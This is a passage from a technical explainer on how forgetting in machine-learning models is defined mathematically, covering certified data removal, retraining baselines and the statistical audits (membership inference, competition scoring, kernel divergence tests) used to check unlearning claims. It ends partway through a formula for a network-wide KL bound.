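# Mathematical definitions of forgetting in machine-learning models and how they are tested

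## What a model is asked to forget, and the comparison with retraining

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove particular data, or an ability learned from data, from a trained model. An unlearning method changes the model to do this, usually without retraining it from the start. The demand first came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased under certain circumstances, and California has a similar statute. Later, engineers also wanted to remove mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples, and safety researchers wanted to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, count six possible uses under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act alone, from reducing bias to complying with copyright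 law. Each use needs a definition of forgetting that states what must be true of a model before its owner may claim that the data or ability is gone.

### How training data end up in the weights

An image classifier is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The program feeds a small batch of photographs into the model, compares its answers with the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with each batch, usually going through the whole collection many times. The finished model doesn't store the photographs as files, but every photograph has influenced its weights. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the weights as a compressed representation of the training data. Deleting someone's records from the training set therefore doesn't change the model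 unless the owner retrains it.

Some training data can also be recovered from a model. The same report cites GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from which researchers recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a less literal form of extraction, in which information about a person may persist in a model's predictions after the organisation has deleted that person's data.

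Subtracting one photograph's effect from the weights is hard because nobody has a record of it. How each batch changes the weights depends on all the earlier batches, and that change affects all the later ones. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) lists this dependence and the random order of the training data among the main obstacles in the field.

### A hundred photographs, a class, a concept

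Suppose a company trains a classifier on 60,000 photographs, 6,000 for each of ten labels such as horse and car. A photographer then withdraws 100 of her pictures, all of horses. Those 100 pictures are the forget set, and the other 59,900 are the retain set. In this task, called data deletion, the company has to remove the influence of a known list of training examples from the classifier.

The model can forget her pictures and still recognise her horses. A model trained without them would have 5,900 others to learn from and would probably label most of hers correctly. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model that has properly forgotten them should do the same. It only has to lose the extra knowledge it gained from training on those particular pictures. One measure of that extra knowledge is the memorisation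 score, the probability that a model trained with the picture gives its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. For an ordinary horse, both probabilities are near 1, so the score is near 0. For a picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair, the score is high because hardly any model would answer "chair" without having trained on that picture.

The company may instead have to remove the whole horse class. The forget set then grows to 6,000 photographs, and a model trained on the remaining 54,000 has no examples from which to learn the label. It will classify a photograph of a horse as a dog or something else. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a user who opts out is in effect asking for a class to be removed.

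Now suppose the request concerns police uniforms. They appear on riders, next to dogs and inside cars, and no label marks them. The company's staff might find 300 examples, but the model has also learned from the ones they missed, so deleting the 300 could leave most of its knowledge of uniforms in place. Concept removal has to remove that knowledge too. Marino and colleagues observe that a concept often has no explicit representation in either the model or the data, which makes the forget set hard to define. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for requests of this kind and call the removal of listed examples "untraining", though most of the literature uses one word for both.

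### The retrained model as the standard

Throwing the model away and training a new one from scratch on the retain set certainly works for both the photographer's pictures and the horse class. Researchers judge every method that needs less computation against this new model, called the retrained model.

Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* introduced the term "machine unlearning" and an early version of this comparison. They were concerned about how data spreads. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for a television show, and news about the show kept arriving on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search record. Cao and Yang measured the completeness of unlearning as the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction, right or wrong. They could reach 100% for learning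 algorithms that use the data only through a few sums. For example, a malware detector that counts how many malicious scripts contain a given feature can forget one script by lowering the counts. On a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector for malicious JavaScript, this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

Neural networks cannot be reduced to a few counts, and their training is random. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the photographs, and a number called the seed controls both. With a different seed, the same 59,900 photographs yield different weights and, on some inputs, different predictions, so there is no single retrained model to match. Cao and Yang allowed for this by accepting any system that agrees with one of the possible retrained systems. This rule is lenient. If the 100 photographs were deleted and the original classifier continued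 training from its old weights, the result would count as complete by their argument, because a random start could in principle have landed on those weights, although in practice no retraining would begin there.

What the rule leaves out is how likely each outcome is. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, put that into the definition. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, a medical and genetic database with half a million participants, with the notice that some participants had withdrawn their data. Write A(D) for the model that a training algorithm A produces from a dataset D. Because A is random, A(D) is a random variable, with a probability for every possible result. Let R be an operation that takes the dataset, the trained model and the number i of the record to delete. R is a data deletion operation if, for every dataset and every i,

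R(D, A(D), i) =ᵈ A(D without record i),

where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Later work extends the condition from one record to a whole forget set and calls it exact unlearning. For the classifier it comes to this. The company trains and unlearns a thousand times with different seeds, and also retrains a thousand times on the retain set. If the unlearning is exact, someone who examines a set of weights from either pile can do no better than chance at telling which pile it came from.

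Exact unlearning does not always change the model. Ginart and colleagues show this with k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts records into k groups, each around a central point. Their variant rounds the central points to a grid with a random offset. To delete a record, it checks whether the record's absence would have moved any rounded point at any step of training. One record among many thousands shifts an average very little, so usually no rounded point would have moved, and leaving the model unchanged is still exact unlearning. Otherwise, the algorithm retrains. This variant and a second algorithm reduced the computation needed for deletion by a factor of more than 100 on average across six datasets. Exact unlearning also does not make the remaining data private, since an algorithm that published its whole dataset could meet the definition.

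For neural networks, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes SISA, a scheme that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' votes. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times as fast on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large and much harder collection of images. It suits the photographer's request better than the removal of a class, because the 6,000 horses are spread across all the shards and every model would need retraining. Sorting the shards by class would not help, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because many algorithms learn by contrasting the classes.

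### How close is close enough

Where exact unlearning costs too much, researchers settle for a distribution near that of the retrained model. The usual yardstick comes from differential privacy, a theory of computations whose results depend very little on any single person's record. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives it in the form due to Dwork and Roth. Two random variables X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

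Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

Here X is the unlearned model, Y is the retrained model and e is about 2.718. When ε = δ = 0, X and Y have the same distribution, so the unlearning is exact.

The set S can stand for any yes-or-no test on the finished model, such as whether it labels one of the withdrawn photographs "horse" with more than 99% confidence. Suppose that 10% of retrained models come out positive, and take ε = 1 and δ = 0. The share of unlearned models that come out positive can then be at most 2.718 × 10% = 27.2% by the first inequality, and must be at least 10% / 2.718 = 3.7% by the second. Lowering ε to 0.1 narrows the range to between 9.0% and 11.1%. At ε = 3 the range is 0.5% to 95.5% (the upper limit follows from applying the bound to the models that come out negative), so the guarantee is of very little use for this test.

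The δ term allows for exceptions. Setting it to 0.01 in the first example widens the range only slightly, to between 3.3% and 28.2%. But the same δ also permits a more serious failure. A method that actually retrains in 99 runs out of 100 and returns the original model unchanged in the remaining run satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A provider who wants to rule out such failures has to make δ far smaller.

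The outcomes in S may be weights or outputs. A bound on the weights also applies to everything computed from them, including the outputs, but the reverse doesn't hold, because two models with different weights can produce the same outputs. Some authors call unlearning that meets only the output condition "weak". Methods that come with a proof of such a bound are called certified removal methods.

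Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q, which is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, measured in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. If the test above is positive for 27.2% of unlearned models and 10% of retrained ones, the divergence between the two sets of test results is about 0.12 nats. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare outcome becomes many times more likely. The bound with δ = 0 limits any such increase to a factor of e^ε.

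Checking either measure directly takes a lot of computation, because each draw from the retrained distribution requires a complete training run, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Marino and colleagues regard the direct comparison as computationally infeasible in large applications. Researchers therefore use indirect tests instead.

### What a verifier can observe

A test of forgetting involves a provider, who runs the model and claims that it has forgotten something, and a verifier, who checks the claim. An established test for data deletion is membership inference, in which the verifier uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training data. This works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the verifier first trains several stand-in models on similar data, knowing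 which examples went into each. The verifier then trains another model, called the attack, to tell from the stand-ins' predictions whether an example was in their training sets, and applies it to the model being tested.

To check the photographer's request, a verifier would run the attack on her 100 pictures and on 100 comparable pictures that the company never used. If the attack flags 60 of hers and 20 of the others before unlearning, and 20 of each afterwards, it no longer detects a trace of her pictures, though a better attack might. An unlearning method can also go too far and make the model's confidence on her pictures so low that they stand out, which is known in the literature as the Streisand effect. The test can't show whether the model has forgotten uniforms, because the attack may fail on all 300 listed photographs while the model recognises uniforms as well as before.

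What a verifier can test depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, the verifier can submit inputs and see only the outputs, which is enough for membership inference and for counting how often the model agrees with a retrained one. Grey-box access adds some of the internal activations. The vector of activations for an input is the model's representation of that input. From representations, a verifier could learn, for instance, that horses still form their own cluster inside a classifier that no longer outputs "horse". White-box access covers all the weights, so the verifier can also compute gradients, or train the model briefly again and measure how fast the forgotten ability returns, which is called a relearning test. Even then, the verifier sees only one set of weights, while exact unlearning is a condition on the distribution of weights that the provider's procedure can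 produce.

A definition of forgetting can place a condition on the weights, the training data, the representations or the procedure. A condition on the weights requires their distribution to match or approximate that of the retrained model. A condition on the training data specifies which photographs to leave out when training the comparison model, either the 300 photographs of uniforms that the staff found or every photograph of a uniform in the collection. A condition on the representations requires that no predictor of a specified kind, such as a linear one, can tell from the activations whether a photograph shows a uniform. A condition on the procedure applies to the computation the provider actually ran. The clustering algorithm shows why someone might want this, since its central points are often identical with and without the deleted record, and nobody could tell from the points alone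 whether the deletion had taken place.

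## Certified removal and the statistical audits that test it

A provider can try to prove that its unlearned models are within some ε of retrained ones. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) gave such a proof for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and choose a label from the sum. Their definition of certified removal requires the unlearned and retrained models to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every possible dataset and every record in it.

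Guo and colleagues show why it isn't enough for the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones. In their example, each training record has a feature that no other record shares. Training gives that feature a non-zero weight if the record is in the dataset and a weight of zero if it isn't. A method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees that weight can tell that the record was in the dataset.

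### The Newton step

Suppose the company's classifier only has to separate horses from everything else. It works from a list of numerical features x for each photograph, scaled so that the list, read as a vector, has length at most 1. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of photographs, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. For the usual penalties this function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point w*. The gradient there is zero, because the pulls of the 60,000 photographs and of the regularisation cancel out.

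When the photographer withdraws one picture, its pull disappears, along with its share of the regularisation. Write Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·xₙ, yₙ) for the two together. What remains no longer balances at w*, and the gradient of the remaining loss there is exactly −Δ. To find the new lowest point, the company needs the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that gives the change in the gradient for a small move of the weights. The update is

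w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

which is one step of Newton's method. If H were the same everywhere, the step would land exactly on the retrained model. This is the case for least-squares regression, where ε = 0 without any further work. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, H changes a little along the way, so some gradient is left over at w⁻. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most

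4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C is the longest gradient that any one example can have and γ limits how fast the curvature of ℓ changes. For logistic regression C = 1 and γ = 1/4, which reduces the bound to 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 60,000 photographs and λ = 0.01, the leftover gradient is at most 0.167.

### The noise that hides the remainder

Even when the leftover gradient is very small, its direction can reveal the photograph. To prevent this, the company must draw a random vector b when it first trains the model, before anyone has asked for a deletion, and add b·w to the loss. This tilts the loss surface by a random amount.

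For any set of weights w, exactly one value of b makes w the minimizer of the tilted loss on the retain set, and retraining returns w when b takes that value. The Newton step returns w when b differs from that value by the leftover gradient, whose length is at most some bound ε′. So if shifting b by up to ε′ never changes its probability density by more than a factor of e^ε, no set of weights can be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A density proportional to exp(−(ε/ε′)‖b‖) has this property because such a shift changes ‖b‖ by at most ε′, so using this density gives a certificate with δ = 0.

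With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the theorem gives an (ε, δ) certificate if

σ = cε′/ε and δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2).

Guo and colleagues use δ = 0.0001 in their experiments, which makes c about 4.39. For the photographer's picture, with ε′ = 0.167, a certificate of ε = 1 requires σ = 0.73, and ε = 0.1 requires σ = 7.3. Both noise levels are small compared with the combined pull of 60,000 photographs, each of which can contribute up to 1.

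The same formula gives a budget for leftover gradients. At ε = 1, a company that trained with σ = 10 can let them add up to σε/c = 2.28. Each removed picture adds 0.167 under the worst-case bound, so the company can remove 13 before it must retrain from scratch with fresh noise. In practice it can remove many more, because Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data, which on handwritten digits was several orders of magnitude below the worst case. Some records use up the budget faster than others. Removing oddly shaped 3s and 8s changed the weights most, while removing typical ones hardly changed them.

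"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" reports a test on a million scene photographs, using features from a network trained on other people's public images. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate covers only the linear classifier on top of the network. If the network was also trained on private data, it needs its own guarantee, such as differential privacy, and the total ε is the sum of the two values.

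### When the forget set is a whole class

For a batch of m records removed in one step, the bound for logistic regression becomes m²/(λ²(n − m)). This is about 1,670 for the photographer's 100 pictures and about 6.7 million for all 6,000 horse pictures, or 40 million times the bound for a single picture. The m² factor arises because H is computed only once, at the old weights, even though the weights must move much further when many records are removed.

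Removing the horses one at a time and recomputing H after each would reduce the total bound to about 1,050. At ε = 1, that still requires σ of about 4,600. With 1,000 features, the noise vector would typically have a length of about 146,000, whereas the gradients of the 54,000 remaining photographs could sum to a length of at most 54,000, and only if they all pointed the same way. A model trained with that much noise would be useless. The bound computed from real data would be lower, but the paper compares the bounds only for single records and batches of ten, whereas a class is a large group of similar records. The company would probably exhaust its budget at once and have to retrain.

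### Certificates for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is non-convex. It has many low points, and a Newton step from one of them may end far from the point that retraining would reach. Guo and colleagues left this case open. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* reports that only a handful of methods now come with a proof for such losses, and examines two of them from 2025.

The first, Koloskova and colleagues' model clipping, pulls the weights back inside a ball of fixed radius, adds noise at every step, and then trains on the retain set without noise. The ball limits how far apart two models can be when the noisy phase begins, and the noise masks the remaining difference. The final phase uses only retained data, so it can't reintroduce the forgotten data. Mu and Klabjan's Rewind-to-Delete adds Gaussian noise once, at the end. Its proof covers only full-batch training, in which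 every step uses the whole training set, but neural networks are usually trained on small batches.

Both proofs cover any subset of the training data, so in principle they cover a class. But they use a looser definition than Guo and colleagues did. It requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from the output of *some* reference algorithm that uses only the retain set, which need not be the company's normal training algorithm. The guarantee is still meaningful because the reference algorithm has no access to the withdrawn photographs, but it doesn't ensure that the unlearned model is as good as one retrained in the usual way.

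The size of ε matters as much as the existence of a proof. The audit ran model clipping with ε targets as high as 100,000, and a certificate at that level rules out practically nothing.

### How an audit refutes a claimed ε

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, provided its assumptions hold and the code does what the proof describes. An audit uses experiments to establish a lower limit on ε.

The derivation takes two lines. Choose any test that looks at a model and either flags it as unlearned or doesn't. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that it flags by mistake. The definition of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability holds for every set of outcomes, including the set of flagged models, so

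TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the test flags 30% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones. With δ negligible, ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. A provider who had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because at ε = 1 the test could flag at most 2.7% of the unlearned models. Applying the other half of the definition to the models that the test doesn't flag gives a second lower bound, ln(0.99/0.70) ≈ 0.35. The auditor reports the larger bound.

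An auditor can only estimate these rates by counting. Suppose 30 of 100 unlearned models and 1 of 100 retrained models come out positive. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 21% to 40% for the true positive rate and from 0.03% to 5.4% for the false positive rate. The auditor has to use the lower end of the first interval and the upper end of the second, which reduces the lower bound on ε from 3.4 to 1.4. That still rules out ε = 1. With 1,000 models of each kind and the same percentages, the bound rises to 2.7. With 20 of each, of which 6 and 0 come out positive, the naive formula divides by zero and gives an infinite ε, while the intervals give no bound.

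The number of models also limits what this kind of audit can prove. Even a test that makes no errors on 1,000 models of each kind shows only that ε is at least 5.6. An audit that reports a lower bound of zero has failed to find a difference, but a better test might find one.

### The 2023 competition and the attacks that followed

The first large application of this idea to unlearning was a competition held from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The organisers trained a model to predict age from photographs of faces, and 1,121 teams competed to make it forget some of the people. Each entry had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining took.

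To score an entry, the organisers trained many original models with different seeds, applied the entry to each, and trained an equal number of models from scratch without the forget set. The models had too many weights to compare directly, so the organisers used one number per photograph: the model's confidence in the correct answer, rescaled so that the distribution of values was closer to a bell curve. This gave two histograms for each photograph in the forget set, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained ones. The organisers then tried many rules for telling the two apart. Some rules used a single cut-off, and others used a pair to distinguish histograms with the same centre but different widths. The organisers converted each rule's error rates into an ε, kept the largest for each photograph, and combined these values into one score for forgetting. They multiplied that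 score by the model's accuracy on the retain set and on new photographs, each relative to retraining, so that an entry couldn't win by making the model inaccurate.

About 40% of the entries on the leaderboard beat the baseline of a few more rounds of training on the retain set, according to slides by Fabian Pedregosa, one of the organisers. The leading entries damaged the model and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The winner first pushed the model's answers on the forget set towards complete uncertainty, and the fourth-placed entry reset or zeroed 99% of the parameters. The fifth-placed team submitted 246 models made by one method and 266 made by another. This mixture makes sense only because the score compared distributions, so no single model had to resemble a retrained one.

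The competition was limited as an audit. Its dataset and forget set were fixed, so a good score doesn't show how well a method handles other deletions. The formula for ε also used observed error rates without confidence intervals, and picking the largest of many such estimates favours rules that did well by luck. This is acceptable for ranking entries, but refuting a claimed ε would require confidence intervals.

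The competition gave each photograph its own cut-offs, and *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studied how much this matters. Most earlier work had tested unlearning with what the paper calls population attacks, which apply one rule to every example. Suppose a retrained model is usually 97% confident about an ordinary side view of a horse and 40% confident about a horse seen from behind. An unlearned model that is 97% confident about the first photograph and 80% confident about the second has forgotten the first but not the second. A population attack with a cut-off at 90% gets both wrong. A per-example attack compares the unlearned model's confidence on each photograph with that of retrained models on the same photograph, and so detects that the second has not been forgotten.

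Hayes and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against existing unlearning methods, on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes) and on Google's language model PaLM 2. The per-example attack was significantly stronger, and under it many methods gave less protection than earlier papers had claimed, or none. Unlearning made some examples harder to detect and others easier. For two of the leading methods at the time, more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to remove leaked more information after unlearning than before. The photographer's request could thus expose someone else's pictures, and testing only the forget set would not reveal this.

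### Thousands of guesses in one run

The limit of 5.6 for a thousand models arises because the auditor makes only one yes-or-no guess about each. The July 2026 audit allows many guesses per model. The auditor divides a pool of candidate data into batches and puts a random half of them into the training set. The provider's procedure trains a model and then unlearns those batches. The auditor then examines the model and guesses, for as many batches as it chooses, whether each was in the training set. If no trace of the data remains, about half of the guesses will be right.

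The auditor first used 50 runs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, to learn what traces to look for. In each of ten further runs, it made guesses on about 3,000 of 4,500 individual images. The network was small, with about 55% accuracy. The audit found that ε was at least 81.5 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set and at least 79.5 for gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set.

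The ε in this audit covers the removal of a whole set of photographs at once, so it can be large even if each photograph leaves only a small trace. By the paper's formula, a bound of 81.5 means that the auditor got roughly two-thirds of its 3,000 guesses right. That is far more than chance would produce, but it leaves plenty of doubt about any single photograph. An ε from this audit can't be compared with one that the competition computed for a single face.

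Zhang and colleagues had certified a Newton-style update by proving an (ε, δ) bound, assuming a convex loss. The auditors applied the method to the neural network, where that assumption fails, and found ε of at least 142.5, the highest value in the study. A provider who quoted the theorem without checking its conditions would have been badly wrong. The result also depends heavily on what the model has to forget. When the forget and retain sets came from largely different classes, the audit's lower bound on ε for the same method was only 10.

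Model clipping and Rewind-to-Delete passed because the audit's lower bounds on ε did not contradict their certificates. For model clipping the bound was about zero at every setting, even with a target of ε = 100,000. These results support the certificates less than they seem to, because the auditor tested the certified methods with six batches of 750 photographs, which allow only 20 ways of choosing half. By the paper's formula, 100 runs without an error would have shown only that ε is at least about 3.2, so the audit of model clipping could not have refuted a claim of ε = 10. The main test also assumes δ = 0, while both certificates allow a small δ. Koloskova, whose method was among those that passed, wrote the audit with two others.

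### When valid retraining fails the test

An auditor can also compare the two sets of models without choosing a test in advance. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use a measure called the hockey-stick divergence. For unlearned models P and retrained models Q, it is the largest value that

P(S) − e^ε · Q(S)

can take over all sets of outcomes S. It is zero if P meets the bound for that ε with δ = 0, and otherwise it equals the smallest δ that would rescue the claim. In the example of 30% against 1%, the flagged set alone gives 0.30 − 2.718 × 0.01 = 0.27 at ε = 1.

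The method splits the samples in two and uses the first part to choose S. It estimates how much more likely each outcome is under P than under Q, using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. S contains the outcomes for which this ratio is at least e^ε. The method then uses the second part to measure how often each kind of model falls in S. To check whether the result could be luck, it shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times and recomputes the statistic each time. It rejects the claim if the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

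Ribero and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used several simple methods to make it forget ten random pictures. They also tested two procedures that retrain from scratch without the pictures, so the pictures can't influence the resulting models. One took half as many training steps as the reference models, and the other used a different batch size. The first column of results gives the share of repetitions in which the hockey-stick test rejected the claim that ε is at most 0.1.

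| Procedure | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half the steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with another batch size | 40% | 0% |

The test rejected the shorter retraining every time, and usually accepted pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. Rejecting the shorter retraining was statistically correct, because a model trained for half as long has a different distribution. The problem is the definition, which treats any departure from one particular retraining recipe as a failure to forget. The looser definition behind the newer certificates avoids this by allowing any reference algorithm that doesn't use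 the forget set, but Ribero and colleagues regard a practical test against all such algorithms as an open problem.

They instead propose a three-sample test that also uses the original model. It rejects if the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. The test measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples by their average kernel similarity. The last column of the table shows that both retraining procedures now pass. The only unlearning method that passes is random labels, which trains the model on the forget set with arbitrary answers.

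This fixes the false alarms, but a method that goes slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained model would pass, and the result no longer corresponds to any ε. Failing the three-sample test is good evidence against a method, but one that passes must still be tested with the per-example attacks. The paper also warns that it used simplistic versions of the methods, so the table doesn't rank them.

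### An adversary who kept the original model

So far the auditor has judged the unlearned model by itself or against the average behaviour of other models. Someone who downloaded the company's classifier before the photographer withdrew her pictures can also compare the unlearned model with the original. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, build their definition around such a person.

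The definition of computational unlearning is a game borrowed from cryptography. The adversary chooses a dataset, and a challenger trains a model on it and hands the model over. The adversary then names a forget set. The challenger produces one new model by unlearning that set and another by retraining without it, then presents the two in random order. The adversary, with either white-box or black-box access to both, must say which is which. A method achieves computational unlearning if no efficient adversary can beat a coin toss by more than a negligible margin, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/k as the security parameter k grows. This is far stricter than a typical certificate. At ε = 1, someone who sees a single model, equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, may be able to guess its origin correctly 73% of the time.

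On CIFAR-10, Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods from the literature, with 128 random forget sets for each setting. The adversary used two simple scores, a standard membership inference attack and the KL divergence between the candidate's predictions and the original model's on slightly blurred copies of the forget set. Unlearned models start from the original and tend to stay near it, so their divergence was much lower than that of retrained models. The adversary won more than 60% of the games at every size of forget set, and more often as the sets grew. When the forget set was a whole class, it won every time with either score. Membership inference often worked because the unlearning methods had pushed the attack's score below that of a retrained model, which is known as the Streisand effect.

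One of the four was a certified method for neural networks, also by a team led by Zhang. With a forget set of 1,000 pictures, the adversary identified its models in 100% of games at all five noise levels, from 0.00001 to 0.1. The settings were loose, but even a tight certificate wouldn't have guaranteed that the adversary would fail. In Guo and colleagues' linear classifier, for example, the company adds the noise vector b only when it first trains the model, and the Newton step adds no new randomness. An adversary who holds w* can therefore compute w* + H⁻¹Δ and check which of the two models matches it. The certificate is still true because it describes someone who sees only w⁻ and averages over all the values b might have taken. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal with a tight bound may be enough when the adversary doesn't have the original model.

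Their first impossibility result generalises this attack. If training is random, a deterministic unlearning method cannot achieve computational unlearning, because the adversary can run the method and look for an exact match. This rules out three of the four methods they tested. A second result shows that if training is deterministic, unlearning succeeds only if it returns exactly the retrained model. Nearest-neighbour classifiers store their examples, so deleting the stored record meets this condition.

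The third result concerns methods that add enough noise to every answer, as in differential privacy, and then leave the model unchanged when someone asks for a deletion. The adversary's advantage is negligible only if ε is negligible. But the adversary may choose the entire dataset as the forget set, so the unchanged model must be indistinguishable from one that has learned nothing, and is therefore no more useful. The proof applies to noise added to the answers. Brimhall and colleagues say that it doesn't necessarily extend to noise added during training, so a useful method that meets their definition may still exist. Such a method would need fresh randomness at the time of deletion.

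### The models an auditor needs

All of these audits need many trained models. According to Pedregosa's slides, the competition used on the order of a thousand repetitions. Brimhall and colleagues needed a new unlearned model and a new retrained one for each of their 128 trials. The July 2026 audit used only ten evaluation runs for the uncertified methods, plus 50 for calibration. But for model clipping, it used 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible forget sets, plus 100 evaluation runs, a total of 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning for one configuration.

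Retraining a thousand copies of a small image classifier is affordable. But Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a thousand retrained copies would cost over $100 billion at that price.

An outsider needs access as well as money to run such an audit. The auditor in the July 2026 study could run the provider's training and unlearning code at will on data it chose, and knew the starting weights and the order of the training data. A privacy regulator or the photographer can normally only query one finished model or, at best, inspect its weights. The provider can run the audit itself and publish the result, but this would only test the procedure. It would not show outsiders whether the company had ever applied that procedure to the classifier it offers to the public.

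## Measuring what the weights still hold about a class

A classifier can stop predicting a class even though its weights have hardly changed. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied a neural network's weights to determine when it has forgotten a class. They wanted an upper limit on how much anyone could learn about the class from the altered network, even with white-box access.

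### A condition on every function of the weights

Suppose the company removes all the horses. Let w be the weights after training, D the full dataset and D_r the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues call the procedure that alters the weights "scrubbing" and write it as S. They write f for anything an attacker might compute from the weights, such as the network's confidence on one photograph. Scrubbing succeeds against f if

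KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

The first distribution comes from training on everything and then scrubbing, and the second from training without the horses and then applying another procedure, S₀. If the two are equal, f reveals no more about the horses than it would when applied to a model that never saw one. An attacker may still guess some things correctly, for example that the people in a deleted set of face photographs have two eyes. The definition doesn't count this against the model because the retained faces already show it.

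The definition includes S₀ because scrubbing usually adds noise to the weights. An attacker could recognise a scrubbed network by the noise alone, so the comparison network needs noise too. But S₀ must not depend on the forget set. If it did, the company could leave its classifier unchanged and choose an S₀ that discards the retrained model and trains a new one on all 60,000 photographs. Both distributions would then be the same and the divergence would be zero, although the classifier had forgotten nothing.

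The company can't know which f an attacker will choose, but Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence between the two distributions of f is never larger than the divergence between the two distributions of weights. A bound on the weights therefore covers every f. This is because f can give different weights the same result, but can't give identical weights different results. For example, suppose a model has only three possible settings of its weights. Scrubbed models end up in them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and comparison models with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence between these distributions is 0.27 nats. An f that gives the same result for the first and second settings lowers it to 0.19, and an f that gives the same result for the first and third lowers it to zero.

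### The bound for one weight and for a million

The distribution of a neural network's weights over all random seeds is too complicated to write down. Golatkar and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the seed. Training on D then gives one definite set of weights, and training on D_r gives another. If scrubbing adds Gaussian noise to both, the comparison is between two Gaussian distributions.

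Take a single weight that ends at a with the horses and at b without them, and add noise of standard deviation σ to each. At any value x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

((x − b)² − (x − a)²) / 2σ².

The KL divergence is the average of this over x drawn from the curve around a. The first square averages σ² + (a − b)² and the second averages σ², which leaves

(a − b)² / 2σ².

If the gap between a and b is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, this is 0.04/0.02 = 2 nats. Raising σ to 0.4 reduces it to 0.04/0.32 = 0.125 nats. An attacker who knows a and b and sees one noisy value, equally likely to come from either curve, can correctly guess which curve it came from 84% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 60% of the time when σ is 0.4.

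For a whole network the bound is

½ E[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ],

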